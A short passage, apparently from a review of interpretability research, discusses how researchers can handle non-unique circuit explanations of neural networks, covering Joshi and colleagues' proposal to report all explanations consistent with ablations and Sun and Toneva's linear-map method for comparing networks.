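Joshi and colleagues propose a more careful way to give up uniqueness. Researchers should report the whole class of explanations that their evidence can't distinguish, and say which experiments they used. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look the same and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. On this view, "the model uses this circuit" should become something like "this circuit and those two others fit every ablation we tried". Nothing is lost if the remaining explanations differ only in wording, but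 if they differ about what an untried intervention would do, the next researcher can test that intervention.

Sun and Toneva's method compares networks without choosing an explanation. It rests on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With unrestricted alignment maps this principle would be useless, because networks that solve the task would implement all the algorithms that fit their layers, and those algorithms would all count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore compare networks' internal states only through linear transformations, so their method still needs an assumption about how networks store information.
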